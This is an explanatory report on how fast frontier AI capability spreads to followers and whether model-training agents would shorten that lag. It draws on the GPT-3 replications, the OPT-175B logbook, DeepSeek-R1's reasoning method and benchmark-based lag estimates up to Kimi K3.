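# How fast AI capability would spread if deployed models could train new models

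## What it takes to train a frontier model, and what changes if a model can do the work

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies train such models, and others reach the same level later. The lag is the time between the first model reaching a given level and a follower reaching it. Its length matters for nonproliferation policy, which aims to keep a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, in few hands until defenders are ready.

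Developers behind the frontier lag partly because they lack chips and partly because training a large model takes know-how that the best teams have only partly written down. AI models can now do some of that work. Companies rent out models that act as agents, carrying out many steps on their own with tools such as a code editor or a cluster of chips. Other developers offer somewhat weaker models as free downloads. If an agent could do everything a skilled training team does, a rival with the chips might need little else. How plausible that is depends on what the team's work involves.

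### The training pipeline

A training pipeline is the sequence of work that turns data and computing power into a finished model. The leading laboratories describe theirs only in outline. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a much fuller account and accompanied the release of six language models with their data, code and logs. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It competes with the better downloadable models but not with the best closed ones, though as far as outsiders can tell, the closed models go through much the same stages of training.

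The team started with text from web crawls, filtered it by language and web address, and removed duplicates and personal information. It ran automatic classifiers over 7.75 billion documents to rate their quality, and about one in seven tokens (words or pieces of words) was rated in the top tier. The team also trained on roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including worked solutions that two existing open models produced for some 250 million mathematics problems. People on the team also read documents themselves, which the team counted among its most valuable practices because it exposed many faults in the data pipelines.

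Then someone has to choose an architecture and a size, and teams often borrow these from existing models. The K2 Team took the main dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the open models, lists similar cases: Kimi K2 started from the design of DeepSeek-V3, and the first Qwen models started from Meta's Llama.

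Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, costs too much to repeat, so engineers settle its details on small models and extrapolate. This works for some choices, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the parameters. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the parameter count, and followed that rule up to its largest model. Other results don't carry over. The team projected that the data mixture that did best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion, though the projected gap was only about two points.

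The large run takes weeks or months on many machines, and parts of it break. Software routinely restarts the job after hardware faults, but loss spikes are harder to handle. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it should fall smoothly, but occasionally it jumps. While pretraining its largest model, the K2 Team rewound the run to an earlier saved state 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. In one case the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and the replay failed at nearly the same step until the team rewound much further. The problem recurred slightly later in the run, and the monitoring software restarted from the same saved state more than 40 times. The team had deliberately allowed this loop so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far to rewind.

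Sometimes the cause is simply bad data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of data in which, for example, a single token filled the entire context. The developers filtered those stretches out. Duplicates caused further, periodic spikes, but the developers accepted these spikes because removing the duplicates from the prepared data would have been awkward.

After pretraining, the K2 Team ran a shorter stage on longer and more carefully chosen documents, and then post-training, which makes a model follow instructions, reason and act as an agent. It trained separate copies of the largest model on five domains by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task in a sandbox or with a search engine, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and used demonstrations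 to train it on what it still did poorly. The recipe did not transfer cleanly even to other models in the same family. When the team applied its mathematics training to a late version of the smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

Evaluation runs alongside this work and also takes judgement. Partway through one stage, a 3.7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about 28 points, with no loss spike to explain the drop. The score had recovered by the next evaluation. An engineer or agent who overreacted to the drop might have discarded good work.

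### Counting the compute

Compute here means the computing power that training uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A standard approximation gives the total for pretraining:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the network. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four.

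The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* has 0.881 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and was trained on 5.03 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (0.881 × 10⁹) × (5.03 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand chips would finish in about 18 hours if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable assumption for the hardware the team used. The largest model activates only 23.6 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the formula uses that number. With 15.1 trillion tokens, its training compute was about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eighty times as much, and the same thousand chips would need two months.

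The formula covers the compute for one clean training run. It leaves out small tests, discarded stretches of training, post-training, and the compute other models used to write synthetic data. A follower who makes poor decisions uses more compute on all of these, so skill and compute can partly substitute for each other.

### What a follower needs, and what an agent could supply

A developer trying to catch up needs compute, data, methods and know-how. An agent can help it use compute more efficiently but can't supply the chips and electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model, including data, compute and talent, at hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent also can't do much to shorten a training run once it has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that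 training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much this would slow an otherwise automated developer.

An agent could obtain only some of the training data on its own. Web crawls are public, an agent can write the filters, and models already produce trillions of tokens of synthetic text. But an agent can't recreate private data, such as the records of a large user base or demonstrations that a laboratory paid experts to write.

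Methods are the training techniques. Any person or agent can read the published ones. Laboratories keep others secret, so a follower has to obtain those from someone or rediscover them.

The remaining requirement is know-how, the practical skill of making a pipeline work, and this is where an agent would matter most. Published reports are a poor substitute for it. Hugging Face, which restarted one of its own runs after a trillion tokens, warns that papers omit the night-time debugging and the bugs that quietly spoil a run. Yet it estimates in the same guide that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough compute. Llama 3 is a 2024 model and post-training takes more people, but the headcount is small either way, which suggests that followers lack experience more than labour. Hugging Face says that teams learn training by doing it, and thinks that those who train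 a model every quarter improve much faster than those who train one a year. An agent would be valuable to a newcomer because it might provide the skill that the newcomer would otherwise have to learn from its own training runs.

Writing code is only part of that. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoTrainess* that an agent in charge of post-training must also plan successive attempts, build suitable data, keep jobs stable, test intermediate versions and keep track of its experiments over many hours. Evidence from inside the leading companies suggests that agents can do some of this work but not all of it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did about 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. Debugging is one of the main uses of know-how, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some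 research debugging tasks that experienced people solve in hours or days.

### Running a known recipe and finding a secret one

Someone repeating *K2-Horizon* has the data, the code, the logs and hundreds of intermediate versions to compare against. If the loss jumps, they can look up how it behaved in the original run. Someone trying to match a closed frontier model has only a target score and perhaps a few hints. An agent could therefore be excellent at repeating a documented run, which takes care and patience, but poor at matching a closed model, which requires guessing what the laboratory did and using scarce compute to test the guess.

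In a neighbouring field, *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. The agents reproduced selected functions of some tools but failed to recover the intended behaviour of a more complex one, RFD3, even where their attempts scored well on a standard measure. Giving them more public information made only a small difference, which suggests that missing details were not the main obstacle. These tools are very different from a frontier language model, so the result is only suggestive.

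*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a rough guess at how much unpublished methods matter: if the leading groups neither publish nor leak, others can learn only what the open-source community knows, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". If that's right, an agent that can only run publicly known methods brings a follower to a point some months behind the frontier, and no further until those methods improve.

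### The routes by which capability spreads

Agents that can train models would add to the existing routes by which AI capability spreads. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of the research group Rethink Priorities, lists publication, replication, theft and leaks among the ways models, data, algorithms and code pass from one developer to another. Publication spreads methods, while staff who change employers take know-how, and sometimes secrets, with them. The founders of the French company Mistral, for example, came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and two had worked on Meta's original LLaMA model, according to the online history Neuron Makers. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer use a rival's finished model as a source of training data.

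A follower can get a model's weights, its trained parameters, through theft or open release. The follower then has the result of someone else's compute, but hasn't necessarily learned how to produce the next model. An agent that can train models would supply that skill, but the follower would still need to find the compute.

A company's control over its agent depends on how customers get access to it. If the company sells the agent as a service, it can refuse certain requests, close an account or stop serving a country. It can't take back a pipeline that a customer has already built with the agent's help, so withdrawing access achieves less the later it happens. If customers can download the weights, the company can't recall them at all. When LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta lost control of them within about a week.

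Released weights can become more capable after release. Nesov (2024), in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, raised this just after OpenAI had shown that extra post-training could make a model of existing size reason at length. A developer might test an open-weight model, find no dangerous capabilities and publish it, and a few months later outsiders might learn to apply the same post-training to the same weights. The tests before release would not have measured the capabilities this adds. A downloadable model that can't manage a training pipeline today may therefore be able to manage one later, without anyone making a new decision to release it.

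### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that compute becomes the only barrier. Anyone who can pay for the chips would get a frontier-level model soon after the leader, whatever the leader keeps secret. The weak form is that agents shorten the lag somewhat, but skilled people, private data and unpublished methods still matter.

In 2024, a commenter on *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* imagined open models doing machine-learning research for anyone with the money to run them, but took some comfort in thinking that most actors lacked the compute to pretrain the next generation. Google had already addressed the idea that May in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It wrote that a model that could fully automate AI research and development cheaply "could give any actor with adequate computational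 resources" the means to reach very dangerous capabilities in a short time. Google made the milder claim that a model that only sped up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, could help malicious actors with their own AI development.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to theft. Attackers who stole a laboratory's AI software could use it to build stronger systems without first assembling a talented research staff. The paper defines a threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from at most a few people with generic technical skills. It describes the routes to such rapid improvement as speculative and acknowledges that AI may never cross the threshold.

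Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It reserves the strong claim for a model that could replace any of the company's teams working on AI capabilities. Below that level, Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A follower who rents or steals only the model would then miss part of the benefit until it rebuilt the tools and routines around the model.

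An agent that reliably runs published recipes is therefore enough for the weak form. The strong form also requires agents to rediscover secret methods and make up for the private data they lack, with the compute available to the follower.

Even then the lag might not shrink much, because the leader also has agents, usually better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies use internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. If those systems speed up the leader as much as rented ones speed up the follower, the follower may stay about as many months behind.

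Compute is also a weaker barrier than the strong form suggests. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how capabilities spread as developers get more performance from each dollar spent on training. The largest investors still reach new capabilities first, but the price of any fixed capability falls and more actors can afford it. So if agents removed every other obstacle, more actors could reach a given capability level each year, even if no budgets grew.

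## Copying GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described the design and the main training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Over the next two years about a dozen other groups trained comparable models. None had AI agents to help, so the episode shows how fast a capability spread when followers had to supply all the skill themselves. The models and budgets were small by today's standards.

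### Which models counted, and how long they took

Ben Cottier examined the episode for Rethink Priorities in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted text token by token, used all its parameters for every token, took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, and had enough training data for its size according to the scaling laws of the time. These laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. The compute threshold was about a third of what GPT-3 took, which was about 6 × (175 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute is only a rough proxy for capability, because a developer can waste it, so Cottier also compared benchmark scores where he could find them.

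By September 2022 he had counted 13 GPT-3-like models. He also studied two that fell short, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B. The table gives his estimates for the main cases.

| Model | Developer | Finished or announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Chinese partners | about October 2020 | worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | better |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | plausibly equal |
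| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | about June 2021 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | about July 2021 | better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-backed laboratory | about September 2021 | probably equal |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | much better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | July 2022 | similar |
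| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | probably better |

DeepMind overtook GPT-3 in seven months. Google took about 18, although it could probably have afforded such a model before OpenAI built one. Cottier attributes the difference to interest, because DeepMind was already scaling up its language models while Google hadn't yet decided this was worth doing. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought both companies' work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

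Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from 2020 to 2022 came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. He found no university, hobbyist group or government laboratory that had built one alone.

### Where the 23 months went

*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) gives 23 months as its main figure for the delay before a deliberate copy of GPT-3, measured from the GPT-3 paper to Meta's release of OPT-175B in May 2022. It puts Meta's whole project at 78 days, including 33 days of training, with another four months before the paper came out. Meta apparently did not start until roughly 16 months after the GPT-3 paper.

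Meanwhile, copying GPT-3 became much easier. Cottier estimates that compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or about $49 million and $6 million with trial runs and failed experiments included. OPT-175B also had a smaller core team, with 11 people compared to GPT-3's 25. Most of the saving came from a new NVIDIA chip, the A100, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 that OpenAI had used.

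Software also improved. OpenAI never released the code that trained GPT-3, but NVIDIA published its own training code, Megatron-LM. In April 2021 NVIDIA published a paper on how to split a model across thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM. Groups that started later therefore had less to work out themselves.

Publication dates also understate the lag. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did. DeepMind overtook GPT-3 about 11 months after that earlier date.

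### Keeping OPT-175B running

The 114-page engineers' logbook that Meta published with OPT-175B is the best record of what know-how meant in practice. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta trained the model on 992 A100s.

According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based partly on the logbook, the team discovered before the main run that a bug in the code that divides the model's calculations among chips had spoiled some of the early tuning runs. The team also found serious problems in the dataset during trial runs on a smaller model. The engineers had about three months in all, which was too little time to search for good settings at full size, and settings that worked on small models didn't always work at full size, so they mostly copied what other teams had published. They then started a full-scale run, saw major problems in its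 metrics, abandoned it and began a new series of runs.

Hardware faults kept interrupting the new series. Over two months, Zhang and colleagues restarted training by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines, in a cluster of about 124 if each machine held the usual eight chips. They estimate that software restarted training at least 70 more times. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved state.

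The loss also diverged at times, climbing without recovering. Going back to an earlier saved state and continuing with a lower learning rate usually worked. The engineers had noticed that when the loss diverged, the activations in the model's final layer (the numbers it computes there) tended to grow sharply, and the loss scale, a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero, tended to collapse. They therefore picked restart points at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

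The team also experimented with other changes during the training run. They replaced the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, with a simpler one, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. A newer version of Megatron improved stability and speed.

*OPT-175B*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website, makes it possible to estimate what the interruptions cost. Training took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,024 chips would deliver in 33 days at the measured speed of 1.47 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each. But the run lasted 63 calendar days, or 56 by the count of Susan Zhang, one of its engineers, so the chips were doing useful work for 52 to 59% of the time. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that covers the whole cluster, the lost time cost $1.4 million to $1.8 million, against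 about $2 million for the productive time. Avoiding all the lost time would have saved somewhat under half the bill, which wouldn't have brought the run within reach of a group with a tenth of Meta's budget.

### What an agent would have had to do

Much of this work doesn't need an agent. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, ordinary automation handled about 99% of the 419 failures that occurred over 54 days.

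An agent would have to make the remaining decisions: how far to rewind, whether to lower the learning rate, and whether to try an untested change on an expensive live run. Rewinding looks like a good fit for an agent, since the warning signs are numbers on a screen and a poor choice usually loses hours rather than weeks. Abandoning the first full-scale run was a harder decision, because the team had to judge that patching would not save it. The bug in the early tuning runs might have been the hardest problem of all, because the results apparently looked usable and somebody had to become suspicious without a crash to prompt them.

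The agent would also need authority over the cloud account, through which Meta's engineers replaced their machines.

An agent today would have more to read than Meta's team did. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks from OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B and other projects, and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn to handle instabilities. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches checkpointing and automatic restarts to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. So an agent that could carry out the OPT-175B training run flawlessly would mostly supply skill that people can now learn from documents. It would be more useful to a follower if it could also handle faults that appear only at the scale of current frontier runs, which the leading laboratories don't write up in this detail.

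### Why EleutherAI fell short and Meta came close

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was founded to replicate GPT-3. In January 2022, the month Meta's run ended, it finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and performs clearly worse than GPT-3.

EleutherAI's failure to match GPT-3 resulted more from a lack of chips than a lack of skill. Its engineers had already trained several smaller models, and they got 117 trillion operations a second out of each A100, compared with 147 trillion at Meta. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the compute for free, and the final model used about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of GPT-3's total. Sid Black, the project's main contributor, told Cottier that compute had held the team back more than talent. Cottier was 65% confident that with enough compute EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022.

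A better training method would have helped almost as much as more chips. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which implied that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Cottier calculates from these laws that a model of 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach GPT-3's loss with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. EleutherAI had used nearly that much compute, though it would have needed a far larger dataset to train such a model, and equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on every task. Until DeepMind published its finding, followers needed three times as much compute to reach the same loss.

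Meta had the compute, but its copy, OPT-175B, was also imperfect. Its average score roughly equalled GPT-3's when the prompt contained no examples, but Zhang and colleagues found that it lagged when the prompt contained one or more. GPT-3 had been famous for learning from such examples. Some practitioners complained that OPT-175B was much worse in use than its scores implied. Cottier had counted it as a replication, which he defined as a model with the same architecture as the original and scores within 2% of the original's, but he later wrote that he probably wouldn't do so again.

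Repeated data may be part of the reason. Meta's corpus held about 180 billion tokens and its training schedule ran to 300 billion, so the model would have seen much of the text more than once. If OPT-175B doesn't count as a success, Cottier's survey includes no successful attempt to copy GPT-3, even though several developers who weren't trying to copy it had already surpassed it.

### What skill was worth in money

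Cottier concludes that limited access to compute hindered followers most, followed by a lack of engineering expertise. Data was a minor expense. He estimates that the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000 to produce, and that an average project spent about 30 times as much on compute. Salaries were also a small expense, at about a sixteenth of the cost of compute.

But cheap labour can still be scarce, and Cottier also estimates what inexperience costs in compute. He models a project's compute budget *B* roughly as follows:

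$$B = \frac{K \times Q \times P \times D}{U}$$

Here *Q* is the FLOP in the final run and *P* is the list price of renting one FLOP from a chip working at full speed. *D* is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, which is lower if the team owns its chips. *U* is the fraction of full speed that the chips reach. *K* is all the compute used, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the compute in the final run.

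For a model of GPT-3's size on rented A100s in 2022, *Q* × *P* was about $0.8 million. Cottier assumes a leading laboratory could manage *K* = 2, *U* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.3, which gives a budget of about $1 million. For a group of four people with two years of relevant experience between them, he assumes *K* = 5, *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.63, which gives a budget of about $8.6 million.

The small group pays nearly nine times as much as the laboratory. The laboratory's cheaper hardware explains a factor of about two. Its skill explains a factor of about four, because it wastes fewer experiments and gets more out of each chip. An agent that gave the small group the laboratory's skill but not its chips would have cut the group's bill to about $2 million. These inputs are guesses, and Cottier calls the model flawed, though he was 70% confident that its broad implications were right to within a factor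 of two. The estimates suggest that skill was worth several million dollars to a newcomer and very little to a company that already had it.

### How much of the delay was secrecy

The GPT-3 paper disclosed most of the method, and Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from it. OpenAI withheld its training software, which NVIDIA and others had to replace, but Cottier judges that algorithmic insights were not a significant bottleneck. The 23-month delay therefore reflects money, chips, skill and the decision to try. It doesn't show how long a follower would need to find a method that a laboratory had kept secret. Cottier's only estimate of that assumes OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws behind it. He thinks another developer would then have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

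Another of his estimates, from late 2022, is more relevant to agents. He expected DeepMind's cheaper method to lead to about 100 more developers of GPT-3-like models by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle, and about 20 after accounting for limited talent. The 100 depends on a rough assumption about how many organisations can afford a given price, and he reduced it to 20 by intuition. If both estimates are right, a tool that removed the skill barrier would have multiplied the number of new developers by five. It would have had much less effect on how soon the first model matched GPT-3, because DeepMind and Google already had the people they needed.

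## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: how far behind open-weight models follow

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning that it wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. It did far better than earlier models at competition mathematics and programming. The groups that copied GPT-3 four years earlier had OpenAI's paper to work from, but rivals trying to match o1 had much less because OpenAI kept its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1 on tests of these skills, together with a paper on how to train it.

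### What OpenAI let slip and what DeepSeek published

OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained some useful hints. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. It published two graphs showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. It also printed a few complete chains of thought, in which o1 tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again. But users saw only summaries of the chains, so a rival couldn't easily train on the originals.

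The gains were large in mathematics and code but small or absent in writing, which suggested to competent rivals that OpenAI was rewarding answers that a program could check. The graphs also implied that the approach deserved a large budget. But nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the method needed a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or a search through many lines of reasoning, as a chess program does with moves, though many researchers guessed that it did.

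DeepSeek found that it needed neither. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starts with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The researchers took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a simple program rewarded each attempt, mainly for a correct final answer. DeepSeek turned these rewards into scores that compare each attempt with the rest of its group:

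$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and the four correct ones earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to judge the individual steps. During training, R1-Zero's first-attempt accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its chains of thought grew longer although nobody had asked for that.

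R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning, with a small reward for keeping to one language. They used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. They then retrained the base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. They also reported that step-by-step grading and tree search had not worked for them, which spared others some expensive experiments. They did not release the training data or the training code, and Hugging Face soon started a project to rebuild both.

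### How long the secret lasted

The method behind o1 stayed secret for a little over four months after OpenAI showed that it worked. DeepSeek had probably worked out the core of the method sooner, because it put a preview of R1 online ten weeks after o1 appeared. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a fairly similar method in the same week as R1. That two groups found similar methods suggests that DeepSeek's success didn't depend on a lucky guess.

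Other secrets might last longer, since DeepSeek was already close to this one. It had published the scoring rule above in February 2024, seven months before o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that an earlier OpenAI paper and one of the company's hires had both pointed towards reasoning, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute at answer time. So o1 mostly showed that this line of work would work at scale.

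OpenAI's lead also looks longer if it is measured from before the o1 announcement. Journalists were reporting on a reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023, fourteen months before R1. If the project already had the main parts of the method then, OpenAI gained more time by hiding that the method worked than by withholding the details.

Knowing the recipe also didn't let DeepSeek build an equally good model immediately. On the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, open models started 12.1 points behind on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after the o1 preview. DeepSeek was therefore either four or eight months behind, depending on the tests, and every later measurement of the lag has the same problem.

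### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which turns scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the idea, which comes from the theory of school examinations. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a slope *a* for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones:

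$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the real scores as closely as possible. It can then compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

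In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it estimated the lag at four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The increase is too small, and the later period too short, to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

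Epoch calculated the lag in months by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and refitting the index each time. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having caught up.

Eight points is more than the top score typically gains in four months. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes 8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

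The 5% rule explains part of the mismatch, because it resolves uncertainty about the scores in the open model's favor. Epoch says the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated score. The choice of starting date matters too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro but more than eight months after GPT-5. Epoch counts from the last date on which the follower's level would still have been enough for the lead, which gives a shorter lag than counting from the first model to reach that level.

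The seven-month figure is arguably more useful for nonproliferation because it estimates how long open models would need to reach today's frontier if they kept improving at the frontier's pace. The four-month figure describes a level that the leaders have already passed.

### Public tests, private tests and fresh starts

The estimated lag can depend more on the choice of benchmarks than on the choice of formula. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in mid-2026 were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private tests, whose questions developers can't normally see, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model passing it. The lag on both kinds of test was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

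The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to be seen as close behind. But he calls their models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus.

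Lambert also describes a trade in training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new ones, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. This lets followers keep up on popular skills such as coding, even without distillation. Lambert expects them to struggle more as the leaders move into law, accounting and health care, where useful data is harder to get.

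The private-test figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults sometimes lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a supposedly private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models reach each score earlier. Most testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck.

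Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models take to match closed ones has roughly halved from one era to the next, which seems to contradict the growing lag. They divide language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), use different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of November 2025, which Kimi K2.6 passed in April 2026.

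This trend is based on only three eras, and it depends on the choice of Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a month later, scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The method also doesn't measure how much the leading models have improved since the start of an era. Followers could copy each new kind of model faster than the last and still be further behind the newest one, because American laboratories now release models much more often. Cloutier and colleagues count a new OpenAI or Anthropic model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

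### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot conceded in *Kimi K3* that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But Claude Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven days before, so many people concluded that China had nearly caught up.

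The main evidence was the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. K3 scored 57 on it, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Using the index's history, scaling01 calculates a lag of about a month and a half. But by scaling01's count, 58% of the index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 was especially good at.

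scaling01 estimated K3's score on the ECI, a broader measure, using early results published by Epoch and Moonshot. The estimate of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) falls between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 also fitted straight lines to the progress of each country's best models and got a lag of 6.1 months.

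Single tests disagree even more:

| Test | Kimi K3's result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast code for AI chips (KernelBench) | level with Fable 5 | little or none |
| Office work with large files (AA-Briefcase, private) | second only to Fable 5 | five weeks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57, against 60 for Fable 5 | a month and a half |
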